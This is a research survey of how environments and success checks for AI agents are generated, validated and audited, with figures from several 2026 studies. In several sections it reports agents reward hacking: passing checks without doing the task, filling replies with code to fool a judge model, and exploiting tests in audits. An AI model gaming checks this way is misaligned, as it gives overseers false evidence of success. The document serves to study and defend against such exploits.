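Many agents use a mouse and keyboard instead of calling tools directly, so they need environments with a screen. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) gave a coding agent screenshots of 149 real websites and had it rebuild each one as a working site with its own database. The coding agent clicked through each copy in an automated browser and fixed whatever didn't work. Building each site and roughly 50 tasks to go with it took 83.5 minutes and cost $3.60.

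The coding agent also writes a private set of commands that read the site's data directly. In a copy of apartments.com, for instance, one task is to sort the listings in Columbus, Ohio, by price and report the name and minimum rent of the first listing. A program runs the same search through the private commands to confirm that the task has an answer, and the pipeline stores that answer to compare with the one given by the agent attempting the task. When graduate students tried a sample of the sites, page navigation worked every time, but search worked 81% of the time.

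At Microsoft, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Fara-1.5*, used live websites where they could and built replicas for tasks that require a login or can't be undone, such as sending an email. They recorded people using the real applications and had a coding agent build replicas from the recordings. The first versions typically had missing features and buttons that didn't work, which people identified over three to five rounds of review. The six finished environments, called FaraEnvs, cover email, a calendar, media streaming, marketplaces, scheduling and a tool for managing machine-learning experiments. Awadallah and colleagues cared more about making each environment detailed than about making many of them. The email environment, for example, is the inbox of an employee at a small IT firm, with calendar invitations and project threads that are consistent with each other.

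The success check for a FaraEnvs task compares the database row by row before and after the episode. A language model then decides whether the changes match the request and whether anything else changed. This would catch an agent that booked Sarah a second massage, an error the day spa's check would miss. If the task is only to find information, the pipeline compares the agent's reply with a stored answer. On live websites, Awadallah and colleagues had no database to inspect, so they had a group of language models score each episode against a list of criteria.

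A replica has only the features its builder included. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 33 real desktop programs, including browsers, office software and creative tools, and generates only the tasks, starting files and success checks.

Checking results is harder in real software because the relevant information is stored in different places. A browser may keep its history in a database and its settings elsewhere, while an unsaved document exists only in memory. For each program, a coding agent works out where the information is and writes commands to extract it, almost 18 on average. A model proposes tasks without seeing these commands, so that the tasks don't favor whatever is easy to check. If the commands don't cover a task's result, the coding agent adds a new one where it can. The 1,000 finished tasks have about seven checks each, and a task's score is the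 share of its checks that pass. GPT-5.4 averaged 88.4%, but it passed every check on only 68.3% of tasks. An experimenter would therefore get very different numbers of failed episodes depending on whether partial success counts as failure.

### The systems compared

| System | Starting point | Where the state is | Environments | Success check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWM | 100 website names | SQLite database | 1,000 (10,000 tasks) | Model's verdict based on database changes and the agent's actions |
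| EnvScaler | Existing task collections | Data in a Python object | 191 (about 7,000 tasks) | Share of final-state functions that return true |
| Agent-World | Tool servers, tool documentation, product documents | Files collected from the web | 1,978 | Generated program, or a model with a list of criteria |
| AutoForge | Tool documentation | Names paired with values | 10 (1,078 tasks) | Exact match with a reference state |
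| ClawEnvKit | Plain-language request | Mock services' data in memory | 15 services (1,040 tasks) | Weighted checks of the call log, output and files, partly by a model |
| AutoEnv | Game theme | Data in a Python program | 36 (358 levels) | The game's own reward |
| Recreated websites | Screenshots of real sites | Each site's database | 149 (7,400 tasks) | Generated program |
| FaraEnvs | Recordings of people using applications | SQLite database | 6 | Model's verdict on database changes, or a stored answer |
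| OpenComputer | Real desktop programs | The programs' own files, settings and memory | 33 (1,000 tasks) | Share of generated checks that pass |

The number of environments in each collection largely reflects how much human attention each environment received. People reviewed each of the six FaraEnvs several times, while AWM's 1,000 model-written applications were added without human review. For an oversight experiment, a few well-tested applications could be more useful than hundreds of unreviewed ones, as long as they support enough different tasks.

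### What AI companies disclose

Companies reveal much less about the environments behind their main models. According to Wang and colleagues, the Chinese company DeepSeek built thousands of executable environments for its 2025 model DeepSeek-V3.2, but published neither the environments nor the pipeline that built them. Its later technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), says that all the substantive changes in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant or agent, were in the data. DeepSeek used standard training algorithms but changed its automated pipelines for synthesizing data and building environments, and steadily increased the number of tasks and attempts during reinforcement learning.

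If the environments account for most of the change in post-training, DeepSeek has a commercial reason to keep them private. Alibaba, ByteDance and Microsoft published the designs above in far more detail, but for models with at most 30 billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of the largest models. Other researchers also can't always use a published design. Wang and colleagues, for example, couldn't compare AWM directly with AutoForge because Cai and colleagues had released neither their code nor their environments.

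### Why the state has to be consistent

All nine systems keep the state in software, outside any language model. If s is the state, a the agent's action and o what the agent sees, the code computes

(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}) = T(s_t, a_t).

When a language model improvises the environment, it instead draws a plausible reply from a probability distribution, given the conversation so far:

o_{t+1} ~ p(o | o_0, a_0, …, o_t, a_t).

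The second formula has no s, so a spa improvised by a model keeps no record of Sarah's appointment. If the booking later goes missing, the experimenter has nothing outside the conversation to show whether the agent made a mistake or the simulating model lost track, and so can't tell whether an overseer was right to approve the episode.

Some failures are visible only in the database state. In an AWM episode that Wang and colleagues describe, a tool error misled an agent into creating a duplicate of an existing event and then adding a session to the duplicate. These calls succeeded, so the transcript looked fine, but the original event in the database hadn't changed. Such episodes are particularly useful for testing overseers because the experimenter can prove that the apparent success is false.

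Environments written in code also let researchers revisit an episode. AWM gives each episode its own copy of the database and restores the original afterwards. If researchers save the final copy, they can later run a better success check on it and correct the outcome label without running the agent again. They can also replay the first half of an episode and then try a different action to find out which step caused a failure. If a language model improvised the environment's responses instead, they would differ in the replay.

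Song and colleagues call an environment consistent if its replies within an episode agree with one another, and stable if it behaves the same way over time. Improvised environments are neither, but code guarantees stability only if nothing it depends on changes. The graduate students found that the success check for the recreated websites was right in only 76% of the cases they examined. The most common cause of errors was that resetting a site filled its database with different random data, which made the stored answer wrong. Rerunning the program that computes the answer detects and fixes this problem.

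Dates can cause similar problems. One AWM task is to return a pressure cooker ordered within the last six months. If the order has a fixed date and the application uses the real clock, the task becomes impossible once the order is more than six months old. To reuse such tasks, an experimenter has to freeze the clock as well as the database.

When a language model plays the user, part of the environment is improvised even if the rest runs on code. Cai and colleagues tested their trained agent on τ²-bench's telecom tasks, in which a language model plays a customer who can also use tools. The same agent passed 76.3% of the tasks when GPT-4.1 played the customer and 90.4% when the stronger GPT-5 did, so the simulated customer probably caused some of the failures with GPT-4.1. During training, Cai and colleagues used another model to find episodes in which the simulated user had made a mistake,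 and excluded them. An oversight experiment would need a similar filter, or at least separate labels for the agent's errors and the user's. Otherwise, when a task failed because of the user's mistake, an overseer who correctly found nothing wrong with the agent's work would be marked wrong.

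## How success checks are built and tested before use

A success check can pass an incorrect solution (a false acceptance) or fail a correct one (a false rejection). For example, it might pass an episode in which the agent booked the treatment a customer asked for but also booked one she didn't want. Which errors are likely depends on what the check compares. Developers can find some of them in advance by running the check on solutions they already know to be right or wrong.

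### What the check compares

The simplest checks make assertions about the final state. The day spa's check, for example, looks for one appointment with the right details. The desktop tasks from Wei and colleagues combine several assertions. In one task, the agent opens a short piano piece in MuseScore, a program for writing sheet music, and adds violin, viola and cello parts. The assertions cover the number of parts, the time signature, the dynamics and the exported file. One requires at least 52 notes, which is the correct total (16 each for piano, violin and cello, and four for viola), but 52 wrong notes would also satisfy it.

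An assertion can also miss work that exists only in memory, so the OpenComputer software tries to save the open file before running the checks. This lets the checks detect correct but unsaved edits, although an agent that ignored an instruction to save might also pass.

Other checks compare the state before and after the episode. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the user wants the song "Blinding Lights" added to an existing playlist. The generated function finds the playlist in both copies of the database and reports which tracks are new, so the check can tell whether the agent added the song or it was already there. The function examines only that playlist, so it wouldn't detect that the agent had deleted another one, whereas the row-by-row comparison in FaraEnvs would.

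The usual check for code is a set of hidden tests. According to Epoch AI, SWE-bench Verified uses the new or changed tests that came with the programmer's fix. These tests have to stay hidden because an agent that can read them can write code that handles only those cases.

Hiding the tests takes some care because the agent usually works in the same container where they later run. The original containers for two collections of coding tasks, R2E-Gym and Multi-SWE, left test material where an agent could read it. Prime Intellect now withholds this material until scoring. In a third collection, SWE-Lego, the scoring program also restores any test files that the agent has changed. In its own training runs, the company has still seen reward hacking, in which an agent passes the check without doing the task. It plans to move scoring to a separate container.

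If the task is to find something out, the check can compare the agent's reply with an expected answer. This is easy to program, but it ignores how the agent reached the answer, and a guess on a yes-or-no question will be right half the time. A check can also give a program's findings to a language model, which then judges whether the agent succeeded, as in AWM.

### Whether a program or a model should decide

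Wang and colleagues compared three ways of checking AWM episodes. In the model-only version, a language model reads the record of the agent's actions. The code-only version compares the database states and the agent's final answer, then returns pass or fail. The combined version, AWM's usual check, gives the model the program's findings with a warning that they may be empty or wrong, so the model can overrule the program.

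Agents of three sizes were trained with each check and tested on BFCLv3, which measures how accurately a model calls functions, on τ²-bench, and on MCP-Universe, which uses real tool servers. The scores below are percentages, with the original models' scores for comparison. Sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Model size | Check used in training | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
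| 4B | No AWM training | 54.92 | 15.83 | 6.15 |
| 4B | Model only | 51.92 | 15.65 | 6.70 |
| 4B | Code only | 55.66 | 14.93 | 6.15 |
| 4B | Combined | 64.50 | 22.57 | 6.70 |
| 8B | No AWM training | 53.83 | 26.44 | 6.70 |
| 8B | Model only | 55.46 | 26.44 | 10.62 |
| 8B | Code only | 60.00 | 29.59 | 5.59 |
| 8B | Combined | 65.94 | 33.45 | 11.17 |
| 14B | No AWM training | 61.25 | 36.69 | 8.38 |
| 14B | Model only | 65.44 | 31.03 | 10.62 |
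| 14B | Code only | 65.04 | 29.50 | 8.38 |
| 14B | Combined | 70.18 | 39.03 | 12.29 |

The combined check gave the best result every time, apart from one tie. Agents trained with the model-only check beat those trained with the code-only check in six of the nine comparisons, so the table doesn't clearly support Wang and colleagues' claim that the model-only check is the weakest. On τ²-bench, training with either of the simpler checks made the largest model worse.

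These scores measure the trained agents, so they are only indirect evidence about the labels. Training can average out some random errors in the labels, but in an oversight experiment each error distorts the overseer's score.

The combined check can also make the labels less independent of the overseer. In one episode, an agent tried to create a routine, but the database did not change. A program looking for a change would have failed the agent. The judging model concluded from the record that the request had succeeded without needing a change, and marked the task as completed. Wang and colleagues present this as avoiding a false rejection. But the overseer reads the same record, so if the record is misleading, both can make the same mistake, and the experiment will count the overseer as correct.

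Wang and colleagues also tested whether the combined check gives the same verdict when repeated. They took 100 episodes from the 8B agent's training and had three models judge each one five times. In the first three rows below, the verdict is either completed or not completed. The last row uses all four of AWM's categories.

| Measure | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with the same verdict all five times | 90.8% | 82.0% | 76.3% |
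| Pairs of verdicts that agreed | 95.5% | 91.8% | 88.1% |
| Fleiss' κ | 0.891 | 0.826 | 0.728 |
| Same verdict all five times, four categories | 82.7% | 65.0% | 69.5% |

Fleiss' κ corrects for agreement by chance. It equals (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e), where P is the share of pairs that agreed and P_e is the share that would agree if verdicts were assigned at random with the same overall frequencies. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

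GPT-5.1 gave conflicting verdicts on about 9% of episodes, and Qwen3.5 on nearly 24%. An experimenter could take the majority verdict or exclude the disputed episodes. Each column compares a judge only with itself, although Wang and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that different models agree. A judge misled by the same record all five times would score as perfectly consistent. The three judges tested did not include GPT-5, the judge used in training.

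### Three tests on known solutions

Before accepting a task, a careful pipeline runs the success check on states where it knows the right verdict. If C is the check, s_0 is the starting state and s* is the state the reference solution produces, the first two requirements, familiar from the day spa, are

C(s_0) = 0 and C(s*) = 1.

The third is that both results stay the same when the pipeline repeats the runs from fresh copies of the environment.

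Running a success check on the untouched environment reveals tasks that are already solved and checks that accept everything. This tests only the case where the agent does nothing, so a check that correctly fails an idle agent may still pass an agent that did the wrong thing.

Running a success check on the reference solution tests whether at least one solution can pass. A failure may mean that the environment lacks a library, that the reference solution is wrong, or that the check requires something the solution doesn't provide. A person or another model then has to identify the cause. A pass doesn't show how the check would handle other solutions.

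A bad check can still meet both requirements. In the day spa example, a check that returns 1 if anything in the database has changed would meet them, but it would also pass an agent that booked Sarah a manicure. A check that returns 1 only if the database exactly matches the reference solution's final database would meet them too, but it would fail an agent that chose a different massage therapist, even though Sarah said any would do.

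Prime Intellect describes day_spa_t2, a harder version of the spa task, as having a budget of $195, but the budget in the customer's message is $200. If the check enforces the lower figure, it will wrongly reject a $198 spa day. Testing the check with a $190 reference solution would not reveal this error, because that solution would pass under either budget.

Some mined tasks have tests that depend on details the issue never mentioned. Prime Intellect points out that running the programmer's fix can't expose this problem, because the fix passes its own tests by definition.

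Running a check repeatedly on the same solution can reveal whether its result depends on chance, for example because a test relies on a network connection or precise timing. If a check wrongly fails the reference solution one time in ten, a single run has a 90% chance of missing the problem, and ten runs still have about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰).

Retrying only the failed runs separates unreliable tasks from ones that never work, but it can also let unreliable tasks through. If one success in ten attempts were enough to keep a task, a task whose check failed the reference solution half the time would be kept 99.9% of the time. Prime Intellect retried failures up to ten times and also ran independent second passes to find unreliable tasks. Repeating runs does not expose a check that is wrong in the same way every time.

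### What validation removed

Prime Intellect applied these tests to several published collections of coding tasks:

| Collection | Before | After | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 | 1.2% |
| SWE-Lego | 4,432 | 4,323 | 2.5% |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 14.8% |
| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 | 52.5% |

The four collections lost 5,615 of their 33,894 tasks, or about one in six. Most of the 56 tasks removed from R2E-Gym had tests that depended on the network or on timing. Multi-SWE covers seven programming languages other than Python. Its tasks had to pass two runs with the reference solution, and another run removed those that scored as solved without any edits.

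Some tasks were removed for reasons other than a faulty check. The defects Prime Intellect found in open datasets include broken Docker images, which prevent a task from running. The percentages therefore measure how many tasks were unusable on its systems for any reason. They do not measure false rejections of alternative solutions, which may be just as common among the remaining tasks.

Two other reductions aren't comparable. Prime Intellect cut SWE-rebench V2 from 32,079 tasks to 6,275, but it first dropped whole languages whose images didn't work, then removed individual tasks. It also made a 468-task version of SWE-bench Verified by leaving out the slowest of the 500 tasks, regardless of whether their checks worked.

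"Validated" can also mean much less than passing all three tests. For TMax, Prime Intellect reports that all 14,600 environments started and finished their setup. This rules out broken images but does not show whether the success checks work. An earlier audit, conducted before repairs, had judged three-quarters of those checks too weak.

### Specifying the solution first

A pipeline can prevent some of these errors by setting out how a task should be solved before building the environment. *AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026) describes an Amazon system that first writes a blueprint containing the solution, the data it requires, distractors that might mislead an agent, and the criteria for success. The system then creates the environment and computes the answer from the finished data.

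In the worked example, a purchasing manager named Marcus buys metals and engineered components for a manufacturer. According to the blueprint, the agent should select the deliveries from his Asia-Pacific suppliers for the third quarter of 2026, calculate the share that arrived on time, and compare it with the target in the company's policies. Marcus's message is much vaguer. He has doubts about last week's report on the Asia-Pacific vendors and wants to know "whether they're actually hitting the mark this quarter".

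Before creating any data, the pipeline checks that the agent will be able to find everything the message leaves out, and that the available tools support the solution. It then builds a delivery log with 800 rows and a policy table with 200. These include four traps:

- Eight deliveries are listed under Asia-Pacific, but another column shows that the supplier moved to a different region during the quarter.
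- Twelve deliveries have an old category name, "Precision Metals".
- One policy sets a target of 85%, but for a different measure of supplier performance.
- The log shows 50 rows at a time, so an agent that stops after the first page misses almost half of the relevant deliveries.

The pipeline now runs the planned calculation on the actual tables. It finds that 78 of the 96 relevant deliveries were on time, a rate of 81.25%, so the suppliers are missing the correct target of 90%.

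Computing the answer at this stage matters because a language model that planned for 81% might not write 800 rows that produce exactly that figure. Noronha and colleagues then derive a list of criteria, whereas AutoForge would require an exact match with a reference state. The agent must report a rate within one percentage point of 81.25%, identify the 90% target and conclude that the suppliers have missed it. Other criteria test whether the agent avoided the traps and looked up the target instead of assuming one.

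Checking that the reported number is within the one-point margin isn't enough. If six of the eight transferred deliveries had been on time, an agent that wrongly included all eight would report 84/104 = 80.8%. That is within the margin, so only the separate criterion for this trap would catch the mistake.

The criteria can also be too strict. An analyst might reasonably include the twelve deliveries with the old category name, because they may be the same kind of goods. If all twelve were on time, the rate would be 90/108 = 83.3%, and the agent would fail even though its conclusion would still be correct. One criterion also requires the agent to apply all three filters at once, although applying them one after another gives the same result.

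AutoGym's validation step looks for other equally defensible answers and for calculations that a trap has distorted. But whether an answer is defensible is a matter of interpretation, and rerunning the calculation can't settle it. For example, Marcus's message never mentions metals, and the agent sees only the message and the environment. Unless something in the environment shows what Marcus buys, an answer about all Asia-Pacific vendors is at least as faithful to his request as one limited to metals.

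If validation finds a defect, the pipeline repairs and rebuilds the part responsible. An agent's failure on a valid task doesn't trigger a repair, so the pipeline doesn't make tasks easier just because agents find them hard. In a test with office tasks, 297 of 350 candidates remained after three rounds of repair in one configuration, and 280 of 350 in another. People then inspected every remaining task to confirm that an agent could reach the answer and that no trap blocked every valid route. They also checked that the criteria matched the task's intended meaning, which runs on known solutions can't show.

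### Comparing the program with a model

The tests described so far use states that the pipeline itself produced. In OpenComputer, Wei and colleagues also examine the states that real agents leave behind. They first test each application's checking commands as they would ordinary software, with correct and incorrect examples and with common faults such as a missing file. An agent then attempts about 15 fairly easy tasks in each application, and the pipeline saves the final state of every attempt.

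The checking program and a language model both evaluate the same attempt, criterion by criterion. If they disagree, the pipeline determines whether the agent or the program was at fault. If it traces the disagreement to the program, it may change the checking code or its documentation, but not the task, the recorded actions or the saved state. It then runs the revised check on the same state, for up to three rounds.

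One of these tasks used darktable, which is photo management software. The agent had to import three images, rate them one, three and five stars, and tag them all "batch_processed". The model marked all ten criteria as met, but the checking program accepted only six. The other four all concerned the tag.

The problem arose because the check looked for the list of tags in library.db, but the current version of darktable keeps it in data.db. The database query produced an error, which the check counted as a failure by the agent. After the pipeline corrected the file name and the query that links tags to images, all ten criteria passed. A check that reported "unable to determine" when a query crashed would have exposed the problem without a second judge.

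In a test of this procedure, Wei and colleagues ran 450 simple tasks. The program and the model disagreed on at least one criterion in 159 of them, and the pipeline attributed 76 of these cases to errors in the check. It repaired 68, 47 of them in the first round. On a separate set of tasks, agreement with human annotators rose from 85.2% to 94.1%.

The procedure can't find errors that the program and the model share, because it doesn't flag the 291 runs on which they agreed. It could also damage a correct check, since a repair counts as finished when the program agrees with the model. Because the tasks are easy, most attempts should succeed, so the procedure has more chances to find false rejections than false acceptances. An experimenter who needs reliable labels for failed episodes would want to include harder tasks as well.

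### Altering the reference solution

Developers can test a check more directly by giving it deliberately altered solutions. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Meta set in a simulated smartphone, used this method. People wrote its original tasks, but the method would work equally well for generated ones.

The Gaia2 check compares the agent's actions with a reference sequence. It ignores actions that only read information, so the agent can search in any way. The agent must call each tool that changes something exactly as many times as the reference sequence does. The check then tries to match every reference action with one of the agent's. Details such as an email's ID must be identical, while a language model compares free text such as the email's body. Each action must also come after any others it depends on, and an action with a set time must happen no more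 than 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late.

Comparing an agent's changes with those in a reference solution is stricter than checking the final state. It can distinguish an agent that put an event in the wrong place and then corrected it from one that got it right the first time. But it assumes there is only one correct set of changes. If the reference solution sends a message through the Chats app and the agent uses the Messages app instead, the agent fails. Froger and colleagues rely on precise instructions to prevent such alternatives.

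To test the check, they altered reference actions in ways that should either preserve or destroy a correct solution, and then compared the check's verdict with the expected one. The same approach would have exposed both of the day spa's known faults:

| Change to the reference solution | Correct verdict | Day spa check |
|---|---|---|
| Book another available massage therapist | Pass | Pass |
| Book a facial instead | Fail | Fail |
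| Add a second treatment | Fail | Pass |
| Enter the name as "Sarah (new customer)" | Pass | Fail |

This method is limited because someone has to think of the changes, as Froger and colleagues acknowledge, and altered solutions may not resemble what agents do. When they used an early version of the check to train an agent, the agent learned to fill its replies with increasingly complex code. This code caused the language model that compared the text to accept the replies, even though they contained no useful answer. They had to add a separate check of the reply's style to stop this.

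The finished check was tested on 450 real episodes labeled by hand, and it agreed with 98% of the labels. Of the episodes it accepted, 99% were real successes, and it accepted 95% of all the successes. A language model given the same criteria and the agent's actions in a single prompt agreed with only 72% of the labels, and almost half of the episodes it accepted were failures.

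## How often generated success checks are wrong

The day spa's check has two known faults, and running it on the reference solution reveals neither. To measure how common such faults are, researchers need to run a check on many reliably labelled solutions to the same task and count its mistakes. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *VerifierBench* for checks written by 19 language models.

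### Nineteen models write the checks

Each model received a task's instruction and the environment an agent would work in, then wrote a program that returns pass or fail for any proposed solution. The model could test drafts of this check on its own solutions, but it never saw the reference solution. Yin and colleagues ran the finished checks on 4,993 hidden solutions to 222 tasks.

The tasks come from six existing benchmarks, so only the checks are new. For 95 tasks, the check examines which functions the agent called and with what arguments. For 80, it examines the agent's interaction with an application or the resulting state, as in the day spa. The other 47 tasks are repairs to real software from SWE-bench Verified.

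The hidden solutions include 1,566 correct ones: the 222 reference solutions, 840 copies with cosmetic changes, and 504 solutions that reach the goal by another route. The 3,427 wrong solutions consist of 2,629 ordinary errors, such as unfinished work and near misses, and 798 deliberate attempts to fool a check.

Yin and colleagues also compared their labels with the results of the benchmarks' own checks, which exposed faults in the benchmarks. They excluded 45 of the original 267 tasks (17%), including all 37 from Terminal-Bench. For 35 of those 37, the program that reads the test results counted skipped tests as passed.

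The scoring uses two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the percentage of a task's correct solutions that the check accepts, averaged over all tasks. The true negative rate (TNR) is the percentage of wrong solutions that it rejects, averaged the same way. The normalized score combines them:

score = TPR + TNR − 100.

A check that accepts everything has a TPR of 100 and a TNR of 0, so it scores 0. A check that rejects everything also scores 0, and a perfect check scores 100. Crashes and missing checks earn no credit in either rate.

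These are the results for eight of the models, in percent except for the score:

| Model | Correct solutions accepted (TPR) | Wrong solutions rejected (TNR) | Attacks accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4 | 94.6 | 7.4 | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7 | 86.3 | 13.5 | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2 | 83.2 | 13.4 | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 56.8 | 96.0 | 0.8 | 52.9 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 56.5 | 96.3 | 3.6 | 52.9 |
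| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5 | 79.2 | 10.1 | 44.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 35.2 | 87.1 | 9.7 | 22.2 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1 | 89.5 | 3.7 | 10.6 |

All 19 models rejected wrong solutions more reliably than they accepted correct ones. Depending on the model, they accepted 21.1% to 70.2% of correct solutions and rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of wrong ones. The gap was small for function calls, where the models accepted 79.2% of correct solutions on average. That average fell to 40.2% for code repairs and 27.7% for tasks about interactions and state, where no model reached 50%.

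The software used to run the model also affected scores. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 54.0 in the framework used for all 19 models and 66.2 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own tool. But Yin and colleagues also ran four GPT models in Codex, OpenAI's tool, and all four scored lower there than in the common framework. More reasoning effort changed GPT-6 Astra's score by little more than a point. Each ranking is based on one attempt per task, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

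These figures are closer to the error rate of checks as first generated than to that of a finished collection. In most generation pipelines, the model that writes the check also has a reference solution, and the pipeline discards or repairs any check that rejects that solution.

### What a reference-solution test would leave

Many of the checks in VerifierBench rejected every solution they received. In the records Yin and colleagues analyzed, which cover nine of the models, these checks produced 87.9% to 96.0% of false rejections.

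In one banking task, the agent has to submit a credit card application and record why a customer is closing an account. GPT-6 Astra wrote a check with a list of permitted tools but left out a harmless query that the task allows, so the check rejected all nine correct solutions. The model had tried to test its draft on a solution it thought was correct, but it submitted the check even though the test never passed.

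In another case, the check for a Django repair task passed the model's own test but rejected all four correct solutions in the hidden set. The check rejected any change to a file named `__init__.py`, and all four solutions changed such a file. The model had tested the check only on a solution that edited a different file.

Running each check on the reference solution would have caught both mistakes. Yin and colleagues' data also allow an estimate of what such a test would leave behind. In a separate run with GPT-6 Astra, 75 of the 222 checks rejected everything. The table compares all the checks from that run with the 147 that would remain without those 75:

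| Measure | All 222 checks | Remaining 147 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 64.0% | about 97% |
| Wrong solutions rejected | 95.0% | about 92% |
| Attacks accepted | 7.3% | about 11% |

The 75 discarded checks accepted no correct solutions, so removing them raises the average share of correct solutions accepted from 64.0% across all 222 checks to about 97% across the remaining 147 (64.0 × 222/147). The average share of wrong solutions rejected falls, because a check that rejects everything scores 100% on that measure. Among the remaining checks, false acceptances would be more common than false rejections.

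Some of the remaining checks leave out a requirement. In one task, the agent has to change the location in a user's profile without changing the name or email address. Claude Opus 4.8's check accepted all six correct solutions but also accepted 12 of the 18 wrong ones, because it didn't properly check the name and email address.

Other checks accept the reference solution but reject a valid alternative. For example, a check for a DNA-analysis task ignored the documented default for an optional setting, so it would fail an agent that relied on it. A reference solution that specified the setting would not reveal the problem. In the run with 75 useless checks, another 23 accepted some correct solutions but not all.

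The test would also discard a third of the tasks, most of them probably about interactions and state, like the day spa. In the main comparison, GPT-6 Astra's checks accepted only 31.0% of correct solutions to such tasks, compared with 92.8% for function calls.

### Correct fixes that mined tests reject

Tests mined from merged code can fail a correct fix because it differs from the programmer's own. Prime Intellect doesn't estimate how often this happens. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports that OpenAI audited 138 hard tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. That rate shouldn't be applied to the whole benchmark, because a task with unfair tests is more likely to look hard. Still, at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%, have this fault, even though people had already checked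 all 500 by hand.

Repairing such tasks takes a lot of work. Engineers spent 404 hours on the second version of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, in which 480 of the 731 tasks were repaired or retired.

Having a model write more tests can introduce more errors. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 for tests that would block known wrong solutions, then ran each test on the programmer's original fix. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, the original fix failed 65. Some of the tests had simple mistakes, such as importing code from the wrong place, and at least one required the opposite of what the documentation described. In a version of the experiment without this step, a language model judged that the new tests had repaired seven of eight faulty tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one repair.

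### Broken applications and websites

Even a perfect check is of little use if the environment makes the task impossible. Wang and colleagues had two models look for defects in a sample of 100 environments, comparing their own system, AWM, with EnvScaler:

| Measure | AWM, judged by GPT-5.1 | AWM, judged by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | EnvScaler, judged by GPT-5.1 | EnvScaler, judged by Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
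|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environments with bugs | 74% | 83% | 88% | 83% |
| Bugs per environment | 4.13 | 2.70 | 1.82 | 2.21 |
| Blocked tasks | 14.0% | 11.5% | 57.1% | 46.8% |

Most environments have bugs, but many affect only a few tools or unusual inputs, so the share of blocked tasks matters more. If the sample is representative, between 1,150 and 1,400 of AWM's 10,000 tasks are impossible.

EnvScaler had fewer bugs per environment than AWM but about four times the share of blocked tasks. EnvScaler tests tools one call at a time, which doesn't show whether the tools and data together make a given task possible. AWM designs its database and tools around existing tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

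The exact percentages are uncertain because Wang and colleagues had no list of known defects to check the two auditors against. Either model could have missed real bugs or reported ones that didn't exist. GPT-5.1 counted about 50% more bugs in AWM than Claude did, and it rated the completeness of AWM's tools at 3.65 out of 5, while Claude rated it at 4.98. Both models found far more blocked tasks in EnvScaler, but they could be making the same mistakes.

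Counting error messages would understate the problem. About 4% of AWM training episodes hit a runtime error, well below the estimated share of blocked tasks. A task can be impossible because a record is missing, even though every tool may work normally. The agent then fails, and the outcome label is accurate, but the failure is not evidence that the agent did anything wrong.

Generated websites had similar problems in a larger study. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, generated 500 sites with 6,842 tasks in areas such as shopping, banking and healthcare. Before any repairs, each site had an average of 12.4 defects, of which 4.9 blocked a task. They sorted the defects into four categories:

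- Structural defects include broken links and pages that a visitor can't reach.
- Semantic defects are invalid content, such as a price field that reads "TBD".
- Consistency defects are contradictions, such as a product that costs $49 in a list and $59 on its own page.
- Feasibility defects are missing steps or controls, such as an "Add to cart" button that doesn't respond.

Feasibility defects were less common than structural or semantic ones, but they were the most likely to block a task.

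To find out which tasks were possible, Zhang and colleagues searched for a sequence of actions, up to a fixed length, that satisfied each task's success condition. Such a sequence existed for only 48.6% of the tasks. They then compared several ways of finding and repairing defects:

| Method | Defects per site | Blocking defects per site | Possible tasks | Human success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
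| No repair | 12.4 | 4.9 | 48.6% | 36.9% |
| Fixed rules | 9.8 | 4.1 | 53.2% | 27.2% |
| One GPT-4 reviewer | 6.2 | 2.7 | 70.4% | 54.3% |
| Full system | 3.3 | 0.7 | 94.8% | 91.4% |

The full system combines fixed rules with four GPT-4 reviewers, each checking for one category of defect. It repairs the defects they find and rechecks the affected parts of the site, which takes about 18 minutes per site.

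The reviewers guided the repairs, so their defect counts are weak evidence that the repairs worked. The success rate of human testers is better evidence. About one task in 20 was still impossible after the repairs. The search counts a task as possible whenever its success condition can be met, so it can't detect a condition that doesn't match the instruction.

### Wrong solutions that pass

To test for reward hacking, auditors ask a capable model to pass the check without doing the task. This measures how many tasks can be exploited, which is different from how often an ordinary agent exploits them.

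In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether three models could exploit the checks in 1,860 terminal tasks without seeing the checks' code. The models succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22%. Of these, 238 came from SETA, a collection of automatically generated tasks, and 171 came from Terminal-Bench and related benchmarks. These counts don't show which group is more vulnerable, since that also depends on how many tasks from each group the audit covered. Human authorship offers limited protection, since the models exploited 47 of the 89 handmade tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0.

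A language model classified which passing attempts were exploits. People reviewed the first 49 tasks it flagged and found no false alarms.

Rajan audited 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark with human-written tests. He compared each solution that passed the tests with the programmer's fix and counted a task as exploitable if the two behaved differently on any input. Claude Sonnet 4 found a passing solution that behaved differently for 11 tasks, or 22.4%. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 57.8% over three runs, so the rate depends on the model as well as the tests.

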